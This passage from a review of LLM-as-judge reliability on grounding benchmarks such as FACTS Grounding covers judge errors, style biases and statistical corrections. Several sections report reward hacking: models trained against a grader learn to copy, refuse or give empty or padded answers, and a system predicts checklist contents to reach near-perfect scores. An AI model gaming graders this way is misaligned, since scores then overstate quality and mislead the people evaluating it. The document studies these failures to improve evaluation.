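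Earlier research also found such misses. For a 2024 benchmark cited by Dev and colleagues, Doddapaneni and colleagues damaged answers in specific ways, such as by adding factual errors or breaking the reasoning. Judges often failed to notice the drop in quality.

### Claims that take several steps to check

To check "Adults outnumbered children by four to one", a judge has to subtract the 300 children from the total of 1,200, then compare the remaining 900 adults with the 300 children. A judge that skips the subtraction will divide 1,200 by 300 and get four, which matches the claim. An excerpt doesn't reveal the error, because both numbers are in the report and only the arithmetic is wrong. Splitting the claim doesn't help either, because it contains only one fact.

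The test with technical standards included a simpler check of this kind. The judge had to decide whether one standard had replaced another and then whether the replacement came before the date in the question. Shah and colleagues tested the second step by asking about the older standard at a date before its replacement existed, when citing it was correct.

Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open-weight model, flagged 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged about 90% of the citations that were still valid on the date in question, so its net score was −2 points. It apparently objected to old standards without comparing the dates. Two worked examples raised its net score to 79 points. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96 and 92 without any examples, so a stronger judge largely solved this problem too.

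Comparing two dates is much easier than checking a ratio or total from a financial table. FACTS Grounding leaves out mathematics, so its judges' published error rates are a poor guide to how often judges pass wrong calculations.

### Misleading notes in the source

Documents often come with labels such as "current version" or "approved". In their main test, Shah and colleagues added a line giving the cited standard's status, taken from an official-looking record. For 24 of the 48 replaced standards, they had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly read "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

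| Judge | Documents only | Documents and the wrong status line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Gemini could clearly work out the answer from the documents, but it almost always accepted the wrong line instead. In most of the missed cases, the judges passed the answer without mentioning any problem. The effect is less certain for Claude. In the pilot, it caught 10 of 12 outdated citations when the wrong line was present and 11 when it was absent.

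Changing the line to "no replacement recorded" didn't prevent the drop, even though that wording was true. Labeling the line as an unverified note or warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but also brought back their false alarms on standards that had only been updated. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 catches, so the stronger judges responded better to a warning, although they weren't safer without one.

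Such cues can also make judges too strict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed a database transfer had moved all 200 rows but still marked the transfer as failed because a false "expert" note said there was a problem.

### Does style make judges more likely to accept an answer?

The best way to measure how style affects a judge is to change an answer's wording while keeping its facts the same. The controlled studies below did this with judges grading correctness or overall quality, not grounding, so their results may not apply to a judge that checks every claim against a document.

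*Hedging* has the clearest effect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took 2,000 answers to factual questions and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that". Judges then compared each version with a reference answer. For answers that GPT-4 had written, GPT-4o as the judge gave these results:

| Wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
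|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 92.7% | 17.9% |
| Confident | 91.2% | 16.7% |
| Hedged | 73.7% | 11.4% |

Confident wording did not make GPT-4o more likely to accept an answer. Hedging made it reject more answers, mostly correct ones but also some incorrect ones. The effect of hedging varied among other judges. It cut Llama 3 8B's acceptance of correct answers from 95% to 48%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by two points. Hedging barely affected people, whose accuracy in a test of 100 answers was 87.3% with neutral wording and 87.0% with hedges.

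If grounding judges react as GPT-4o did, a model that writes "The clinic appears to have treated 300 children" could lose points for caution even though the claim is supported. A judge could also be right to reject the hedge if the source states the fact plainly, because "appears to" would understate the source's certainty.

A confident tone or extra length can sway small judges. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters which of two summaries with the same content was better overall. Padding one summary with redundant text, or making its tone more assertive, shifted 4% to 11% of the verdicts toward it.

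When judges in the uncertainty study compared two answers, they slightly preferred neutral wording to confident wording, the opposite of what Tapwal and colleagues found. This may be because the uncertainty study added explicit phrases such as "very confidently", which can sound odd, while Tapwal and colleagues changed the tone throughout. Tapwal and colleagues report no margins of error, so the exact size of their effect is uncertain.

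Their test of remedies is more useful for grounding. Giving the judges a list of criteria, including fluency, increased the shift to between 8% and 14%. Having them first quote evidence in notes they could not later change reduced it to 2% or less. In FACTS Grounding's JSON template, by contrast, the judge writes the label before the excerpt, so it may look for a quotation to justify that label. Asking for the excerpt first would be an easy change to test.

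Quotations may also make an answer look better. Some pairs in ContextualJudgeBench contain two equally faithful and complete answers, one longer than the other. In many of these pairs, a model lengthened one answer by inserting direct quotations from the source. Judges were instructed to prefer the concise answer in such cases, but GPT-4o chose it in both presentation orders only 12.9% of the time and o1 15.3%. These scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the judges systematically preferred the longer answers. Telling them to judge only conciseness helped somewhat.

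This experiment changed length and quotations together, so we can't tell which the judges preferred. Both answers were faithful, so preferring the longer one wasn't a grounding error. A quotation would lead to a false accept if it distracted the judge from an unsupported claim nearby, such as "mostly for asthma" in "The clinic treated '1,200 patients, of whom 300 were children', mostly for asthma." A direct test would add accurate quotations to ungrounded answers and measure whether judges passed more of them.

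## Can a model score well without answering well?

A score that only penalizes unsupported claims rewards models for saying little. A model asked to describe the clinic from the first section could pass by replying "The clinic treats patients", because the document supports that one claim. A fuller description with 20 claims could fail on any of them.

Jacovi and colleagues give three examples of answers that are fully grounded but useless. The first responds to a request for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy by saying that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The second explains a drop in revenue by saying that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The third responds to a question about the main causes of the Great Depression by saying that it had many causes and effects.

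Measuring how much a model leaves out requires a complete list of what it should have said, which most documents don't come with. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoided this problem by using Formula 1 timing data, from which a program can derive every relevant fact about a decision such as when to change tires. Six models explained such decisions in three languages. In Portuguese, 89% of Grok 4.3's claims were supported, the highest share, but they covered only 46% of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest share of supported claims, 82%, but covered 84% of the facts. Claude ranked first and Grok last on a score that combined the two measures.

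Grok's exact ranks mean little, because GPT-5.5 almost matched it on support and three other models were within two points of it at the bottom on coverage. The difference between languages matters more. On a smaller set of English prompts, Grok covered 84% of the facts, but its share of supported claims was almost the same as in Portuguese, so a score based on support alone would not have shown the difference in coverage. When the English prompt told five of the models to state every fact they could support, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%.

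### The eligibility filter

To exclude evasive answers, FACTS Grounding includes a separate check of *eligibility*, meaning whether an answer addresses the request well enough to be graded for grounding. In the first version, the three judge models each listed the instructions in the request, including implied ones, and ranked them by importance. They then checked the answer and a baseline answer against each instruction and reported no issues, minor issues or major issues. The filter disqualified an answer only if all three judges found major issues. A disqualified answer counted as inaccurate even if it was fully grounded.

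Jacovi and colleagues say this filter lowered scores by 1% to 5%. The average scores they publish fell by somewhat less, between 0.4 points for o1-preview and 2.9 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which lost first place as a result. These drops understate how many answers the filter removed, because removing an answer that a judge had already failed doesn't change that judge's score. On the private half of the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from the Gemini judge fell by 6.4 points, so the filter must have removed at least 6.4% of Claude's answers there.

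To choose the filter's prompts, Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 answers with human labels. The published error rates imply 150 "positive" and 300 "negative" answers, but the paper doesn't say which class is the ineligible one. If "positive" meant eligible, the judges would have accepted only 37%, 26% and 19% of the eligible answers. Even if no two of them had accepted the same answer, all three would have rejected the remaining 17%. That is hard to square with the small drops on the leaderboard, so "positive" probably means ineligible. On that reading, the chosen prompts gave these results:

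| Judge | Ineligible answers caught (of 150) | Eligible answers wrongly flagged (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 (37%) | 49 (16%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39 (26%) | 37 (12%) |
| GPT-4o | 29 (19%) | 16 (5%) |

Each judge missed most of the ineligible answers, and the filter catches even fewer because all three must agree to reject an answer. It can catch at most the 29 answers that GPT-4o caught, or 19%. If the judges' errors were independent, it would catch about 2% (0.37 × 0.26 × 0.19), or three answers. The true figure is probably between these, since judges' errors usually overlap. The human labelers may have marked answers ineligible for faults that the judges treated as minor, which would make the judges look worse than they were.

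Jacovi and colleagues chose unanimity to keep the benchmark focused on grounding while removing the worst answers. If one judge's objection were enough to disqualify an answer, and the judges' errors were independent, the filter would catch 63% of the ineligible answers but also disqualify 31% of the eligible ones. Unanimity disqualifies at most 5% of the eligible answers. The choice is reasonable for a test of grounding, but it lets an answer pass the filter without being very helpful.

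The chosen prompts also included the request but not the document. A judge can recognize "many causes and effects" as vague without the document, but it can't detect that an answer with two causes has left out three more. Yet the judges caught an even smaller share of ineligible answers when they could see the document: 26% for Claude, 8% for Gemini and 11% for GPT-4o.

In the second version, the two new grounding judges also check eligibility. Cheng and colleagues do not publish the judges' error rates on this task or the rule for combining their verdicts, so it is unclear whether the filter has improved.

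### Harmless edits that raise a score

Some graders give higher scores for phrases that add no information. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, searched for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries and appended one of them, "the document discusses", to other summaries. Four graders, including MiniCheck, then scored those summaries 0.10 to 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same increase as when people corrected real errors. The phrase by itself also scored higher than the original summaries.

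In an example Ramprasad and Wallace chose for its large effect, a grader called AlignScore gave a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 a score of 0.33. Adding a sentence that claimed the summary matched the document raised the score to 0.76, which would have turned a fail into a pass with a pass mark of 0.5, like Vectara's.

This trick is unlikely to work on FACTS Grounding. The scores from GPT-4o mini, the only prompted judge in the study, hardly changed. Adding harmless text also can't make an answer with an unsupported claim pass under the FACTS rule, unless the text causes the judge to miss that claim.

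### Training a model against a grader

Training can find such weaknesses even when no one is looking for them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a version of MiniCheck scored each answer by the share of its sentences that the passages supported. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones. The researchers also tried two common safeguards, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model and a penalty for copying.

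| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% | 46% |
| Grader's score only | 99% | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| With drift penalty | 92% | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% | 42% |
| With copying penalty | 92% | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% | 20% |

(An empty sentence is one that the question alone already supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.)

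All three trained versions scored higher than the original model but included fewer of the expected answers. Copying raises the score because a passage nearly always supports a sentence taken from it, whereas sentences the original model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. When a penalty removed this advantage, the model instead produced refusals and empty sentences, which are also unlikely to be marked unsupported.

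Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence earned credit only if the model had written it itself, it said more than the question did, and the passages supported it. They tested this on four models and five sets of questions. At the median, the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two model judges rated the answers about as good as the original models' answers. But the new method averaged 90.6% on the plain support score, compared with 92.7% for models trained on that score with the drift penalty, whose answers the judges rated lower. Ranking the two methods by the support score would therefore have favored the one with worse answers. The new reward also gives no credit for declining, and the models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

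Training against the FACTS judges could encourage short answers even more strongly than Pham and colleagues' reward does, because a single unsupported sentence fails the whole answer under the FACTS rule instead of just lowering the share of supported sentences. The eligibility filter would discourage only the most evasive replies.

### Rewarding detail

Models can also exploit the obvious remedy, which is to reward them for including more facts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to give detailed answers whose claims a grader checked against web search results. This tests truth rather than grounding in a supplied document, but it has the same weakness. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

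Training a model with a reward only for the share of its claims that were supported raised that share from 45% to 70%, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims raised that number from 30 to 38 per answer, but GPT-4o's preference fell to 37% as more of the facts were off topic. Replacing this second reward with one for relevance gave the best balance, with 68% of claims supported and GPT-4o preferring the trained model's answers 54% of the time.

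In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this and four similar methods. They retrained the same Llama model with each method and found almost no significant gains over the untrained model. They used only a tenth of the published training for Chen and colleagues' method, so this isn't a full test of it. About 36% of the biographies from the model trained with that method contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. The other models that wrote long answers included such claims at least as often, so the reward may not be the cause.

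Another of the five methods, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, 37% compared with 35% for the untrained model. Its answers were very short, averaging 0.4 supported claims, while the untrained model averaged 12. On a second set of questions, most of FAITH's answers contained no checkable claims. FAITH's average is 10% if these answers count as zero and 78% if they are left out. How empty answers are scored can thus matter far more than any difference between the training methods. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims and the refusal rate along with the main score.

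### Checklists of required facts

FACTS Multimodal, the part of the FACTS suite with questions about images, measures omissions directly. For each question, people list facts and mark which are essential to a good answer. A judge checks whether the model's answer includes the essential facts, which gives a *coverage* score. The judge separately checks whether the answer contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer must pass both checks to count as accurate.

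Models with similar combined scores can differ on coverage and contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage check on 68% of questions and avoided contradictions on 59%, compared with 60% and 65% for GPT-5. Their combined scores were 47% and 44%. If the benchmark had only penalized contradictions, GPT-5 would have led by six points.

Checklists also seem to make omissions easier to catch. Measured against human labels, and assuming that "positive" in the published results means complete, the coverage judge caught 83% of incomplete answers but wrongly failed 36% of complete ones. The eligibility judges in FACTS Grounding caught 19% to 37% of ineligible answers, though the two tests used different material. The coverage judge's threshold for passing was half the essential facts, so an answer could pass with several missing.

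Someone has to write each checklist, which would be a lot of work for the 1,719 requests in FACTS Grounding. Developers can also tailor answers to a checklist whose contents they know or can guess. For *Insider Knowledge* (2026), Dietz, Li and colleagues built a system that predicts which facts a checklist will contain and assembles a report from sentences that state them. They tested it on 19 requests whose checklists people had written without help from a language model. In some versions, the system ran the judge's own prompts on each candidate sentence and discarded those that failed. In others, it received the actual checklist, to simulate a perfect guess. The system could reach near-perfect scores when the prompts or the checklist leaked or were predictable.

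Secret checklists would prevent the most direct form of this, but a grounding score without a checklist is also vulnerable. Jacovi and colleagues published their judges' prompts, so a developer could run them on a model's draft and delete every sentence that a judge labels unsupported. This filtering might make the answers better grounded, and Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might too. But it would also delete supported sentences that the judge wrongly rejects and keep unsupported ones that it misses, so the score would rise more than the quality.

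### Counting refusals separately

Refusing to answer is the extreme case of saying little, but it is right when the document doesn't contain the answer. A single score can't show whether a model refuses at the right times. *Trust-Score*, a measure used in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), therefore averages separate results for correct answers, appropriate refusals and accurate citations. The paper also reports the share of questions each model answered.

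*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares three commercial systems that answer questions from a customer's documents. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the systems. Each system had 1,000 documents and answered 1,000 questions three times. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions.

| System | Correct when it answered | Refusals, all questions | Answered when the documents had no answer |
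|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 11.1% | 17% |
| Gemini | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98% |

The systems look almost identical in the first column, but the last column shows that Gemini nearly always answered questions it should have declined. Of its 53 answers to those questions, 33 were factually correct, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. A test that checked only factual accuracy would have counted those 33 as successes.

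CustomGPT.ai's low rate in the last column came with many unnecessary refusals. Only 45 of its roughly 330 refusals were on questions that the documents couldn't answer. The comparison is rough because there were just 18 unanswerable questions, and because the OpenAI and Gemini systems received an instruction to decline that CustomGPT.ai's did not. Even so, Gemini's result is too extreme for the small sample to explain.

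Every request in FACTS Grounding should be answerable, so a refusal is normally a failure, and the eligibility filter is the main safeguard against rewarding one. Publishing the share of each model's answers that the filter disqualifies would take almost no extra work and would show which models rely on saying little.

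## What does a score mean once judge errors are counted?

A FACTS Grounding score is the share of a model's answers that the judges passed, averaged over the judges. Estimating the share that are actually grounded requires correcting for the judges' errors. Using the published error rates for this gives the two lowest-scoring models on the current leaderboard a negative share of grounded answers, so those rates can't be right for every model.

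### From grounded answers to a score and back

Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are grounded, and that a judge has a false-reject rate of 10% and a false-accept rate of 30%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge will pass 720 of the 800 grounded ones and 60 of the 200 ungrounded ones, for a score of 78%. In general, if θ (theta) is the grounded share, the expected score is

score = θ × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − θ) × false-accept rate

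With the same judge, a model with only 20% grounded answers would score 42%, mostly because the judge would pass 240 of its 800 ungrounded answers. The true gap of 60 points between the two models would shrink to 36. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use these error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to show that the direction of the bias depends on the model. The score is too high if fewer than 75% of the model's answers are truly grounded and too low if more are.

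Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (score − false-accept rate) ÷ (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

For the first model, the corrected score is (0.78 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues propose using it for model judges, with error rates measured on answers that people have labeled.

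One test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and a tenth of the human choices were used to measure its errors. The uncorrected results were biased for all six models. The correction brought the average error close to zero, and its 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

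The correction works even if the share of grounded answers differs between the validation set and the tested model's answers, because each error rate is calculated separately for grounded and ungrounded answers. But the judge's error rates have to be the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues warn that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break this condition.

### The FACTS scores, corrected

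By the counts rebuilt earlier, the two current FACTS judges have an average false-reject rate of about 22% and an average false-accept rate of about 42%. For the panel's score, the equation becomes

score = 0.42 + 0.36 × θ

A model with no grounded answers should therefore score about 42%, and one with only grounded answers about 78%. The best published score, 74.2%, is near the top of that range. The table applies the correction to some of the scores that Cheng and colleagues published.

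| Model | Published score | Corrected grounded share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 22% |
| o3 | 36.2% | −16% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | −35% |

After correcting for judge errors, a one-point difference in score corresponds to a difference of about 2.8 percentage points in the share of answers that are grounded, so a 5-point gap between two models becomes a gap of about 14 points. The corrected share is higher than the score for models with more than about 66% grounded answers and lower for the rest.

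The results in the last two rows are impossible. If the panel's error rates are wrong for o3 and o4-mini, they may also be wrong for GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though those results fall between 0% and 100%.

### Why some estimates are negative

Chance explains part of the problem. The false-accept rate was estimated from only 68 ungrounded answers, so the lowest possible score of 42% is uncertain by about 8 to 11 points either way, depending on how much the two judges' errors overlap. That range includes o3's score but not o4-mini's. Chance could fully explain o3's score only if almost none of its answers were grounded, which is hard to believe.

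The equation doesn't account for disqualified answers, which also lower the scores. They lowered scores by up to 2.9 points in the first version, but Cheng and colleagues don't report the reduction for the second. If disqualifications lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 3 points, its corrected estimate would be 98% instead of 90%. The estimate for o4-mini is below zero, and disqualifications would have to have lowered its score by almost 13 points to bring the estimate up to zero.

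The main cause is probably that the judges' error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. A judge is more likely to reject an answer with several unsupported claims than one with a single subtle addition. If o4-mini's ungrounded answers tend to have more errors or more obvious ones, the panel will pass fewer than 42% of them. If the false-accept rate for o4-mini were 15%, its score would imply that 23% of its answers were grounded. Its false-reject rate could differ too, because a longer answer gives a judge more chances to reject a supported claim.

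The first panel's results show how much the choice of validation set matters. Before disqualification, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental scored 85.6%, which corresponds to 93% grounded answers using the three judges' error rates on the first validation set, but 76% using their error rates on the second. Some of the difference may come from the judges' prompts, which probably weren't all the same in the two tests.

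### What the published margin of error covers

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score has a published 95% margin of ±2.0 points. This margin estimates how much the score might change if Google had sampled different but similar prompts. It does not cover the judges' errors, which would push the score in the same direction no matter how many prompts were used.

Jacovi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 860 of o1-mini's answers, and it passed 50.2% of them, with a published margin of ±3.3 points. The standard formula for a random sample of that size gives exactly the same margin, so the published figure doesn't include any other uncertainty, such as errors by the judge.

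The correction stretches the margin along with the score, so ±2.0 points becomes ±5.5. The uncertainty in the error rates adds more. Lee and colleagues combine the sources as follows:

variance of θ = [variance of score + (1 − θ)² × variance of false-accept rate + θ² × variance of false-reject rate] ÷ (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)²

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives a margin of about ±11 to ±13 points, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap. Even if the panel's error rates apply to this model, the interval around the 90% estimate runs from somewhat below 80% to 100%.

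The formula also shows which labels would help most. When about 90% of a model's answers are grounded, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-reject rate, even though that rate is estimated from 252 answers, because θ² is much larger than (1 − θ)². When about 50% are grounded, the uncertainty comes mostly from the 68 ungrounded answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten answers of each class first, then dividing the remaining labels between the classes to make the interval as short as possible. This is harder for grounding, because nobody knows which answers are ungrounded until someone checks them. Planting errors would produce more ungrounded answers, but planted errors might be easier to spot than natural ones.

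To measure one model, it may be better to skip the judges and label its answers directly. Labeling 320 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers would give a margin of about ±3.4 points, far smaller than the corrected score's margin with a validation set of the same size. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than using the same number of labels directly on a model's answers. If the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%. Just under that limit, the judge has an advantage only for models with a true score near 50%, but with error rates of 10% it has an advantage for true scores from about 17% to 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction's main advantage is that one set of labels can be used for any number of models, but this works only if the judge's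 error rates are the same for all of them.

### How a correction can reverse a comparison

The divisor in the correction, 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes grounded and ungrounded answers equally often. The FACTS panel's J is 0.36, equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 68%.

Dividing by a small J turns small mistakes into large ones. If 90% of a model's answers are grounded and the panel's false-reject rate is 5 points higher for this model than on the validation set, the model's score will be 4.5 points too low and its corrected share 12 points too low.

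In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison between two models. The test used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores using either the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers alone or separate error rates for each model. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

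| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake two or three times larger. Both judges wrongly rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but no more than 3% of Qwen's, so applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma 3 counted many of its wrongly rejected answers as real errors. With Mistral Large as the judge, this correction changed Gemma 3's score from 70% to 24%, when its true score was 77%. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong ranking, but the intervals were too wide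 to be useful because the judges' J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09 and 0.18.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check clearly flagged a problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference included zero. Yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded a tie, when the models were almost exactly tied. A large difference in J is therefore good evidence against sharing error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

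The judges in this test graded reasoning rather than grounding, and the models they graded were small. But the same arithmetic applies to FACTS, where the judges' error rates could differ between models, for example because of self-preference.

### Labeling some of each model's answers

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, avoids borrowed error rates by having people label a random sample of answers from each model under test. In its simplest form, it measures how far the judge's score is from the human score on those answers and adjusts the judge's score on the rest by the same amount. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ (lambda), for how much the judge should count:

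estimate = human score on labeled answers + λ × (judge's score on unlabeled answers − judge's score on labeled answers)

Suppose people label 200 of a model's answers and find that 85% are grounded. The judges pass 70% of the same 200 answers and 74% of the model's other answers, so the others look slightly better than the sample. Simple PPI sets λ to 1 and estimates that 89% of the answers are grounded. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judges and gives 85%. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. For a panel as weak as the one in FACTS, λ would be about 0.3 and the estimate would be 86%.

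As J approaches zero, so does the best λ. The estimate then relies on the human labels alone, while the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes very unstable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even simple PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes that the labeled answers are a random sample of the answers under test.

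They also compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using human choices for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for how often people preferred one model were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human choices alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added little or no precision.

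For FACTS, given the panel's published error rates, PPI++ would make the confidence interval from 200 human labels only about 5% narrower. A better judge would narrow it more, because its verdicts would more accurately predict how humans would label the remaining answers.

PPI++ also had mixed results in Fiedler's biology test. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other, when the true lead was 4.8. Doubling the number of labels hardly changed the estimates but narrowed the intervals, which then excluded the true lead with both judges. The labeled third of the questions may have suited Gemma 3 better than the rest did. In the other three subjects, all the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference.

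The main drawback of PPI++ is that it needs new labels for every new model. Labeling 200 answers from each of the 15 models in the FACTS results would take 3,000 labels. One person working at the pace of the practiced annotators in the study by Rashkin and colleagues would need about 15 hours per model. FACTS would probably take longer, because its answers and documents can be much longer than a news summary and article. Reusing one model's labels for another doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that the estimate would then be unbiased only if λ were 1/J, which turns PPI++ back into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

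### A guarantee for individual answers

A corrected score describes a model's answers as a group, but someone who uses a judge to filter individual answers needs to know how many bad ones will get through. Goo and colleagues address this with *split-conformal calibration*, a way of choosing a judge's pass mark from labeled examples.

Their judge gives each citation a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the cited passage is to support the claim. Suppose people have found 99 unsupported citations, and the aim is to catch 90% of future ones. The method sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold. The judge then flags every citation that scores at or below it. With *n* labeled unsupported citations and a tolerance α for the share missed, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

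*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The proof has two steps:

1. If the new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99 labeled ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores.
2. The judge flags the new citation if its rank is 90th or lower, and the probability of that is 90 in 100.

Tied scores can only raise the probability, because the judge also flags scores equal to the threshold.

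Adding 1 to *n* matters when there are few labels. With 25 labeled citations and a target of 90%, a threshold chosen without this adjustment caught 85% of unsupported citations, while the adjusted one caught 92%. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine labeled cases.

The proof holds even if the judge is inaccurate. A poor judge would still catch 90% of unsupported citations, but it would also flag many supported ones, and someone would have to review them. The 90% is an average over all the labeled samples that could have been drawn, so the threshold from one sample may catch fewer.

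The assumption in the first step, which statisticians call *exchangeability*, is the weak point. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using QASA, a set of questions about research papers, by pairing answers with irrelevant passages from the same paper. These mismatches were easy to detect, with an average judge score of 0.20. Human-labeled unsupported claims from SciFact were harder and averaged 0.50. The threshold was meant to catch 90% of unsupported claims but caught only 37% of those from SciFact. Resetting it using the harder claims restored the guarantee, but more citations then needed review.

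A grounding benchmark could have the same problem whenever new models make subtler errors than those in its validation set. The FACTS judges also return labels instead of scores, so they would need to output degrees of confidence before anyone could set such a threshold.

### What a benchmark should publish

Fiedler recommends that evaluations state whether their scores are corrected, what their intervals cover, and how accurate the judge is for each model. The table applies these recommendations to grounding benchmarks and adds some others based on the FACTS example.

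| Information | What it allows readers to do | Published for the second version of FACTS Grounding? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of correct and incorrect verdicts for each judge, by human label | Calculate both error rates and their margins | Not directly, but precision and recall allow the counts to be rebuilt |
| Error rates for several answering models | See whether one correction fits all of them | No |
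| How often the judges make the same errors | Calculate the uncertainty of the panel's average | No |
| Each judge's score for each model | Check for self-preference and differences in strictness | No, although the first version did this |
| Scores before disqualification | Separate ungrounded answers from evasive ones | No, although the first version did this |
| Intervals that include judge error | Tell whether a gap between models could be due to the judges | No |

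Google could provide most of these figures with very little work, because it must already have them or could calculate them from verdicts it has collected. Error rates for each model would require new human labels. With 100 labeled answers from each of the 15 models, or 1,500 in total, the margin of error on each model's grounded share would be about 6 points for a model at 90% and 10 points for one at 50%. These samples would be too small to rank models with similar scores, but they would probably show whether o4-mini scores 29% because most of its answers are ungrounded or because the judges are unusually strict with it.
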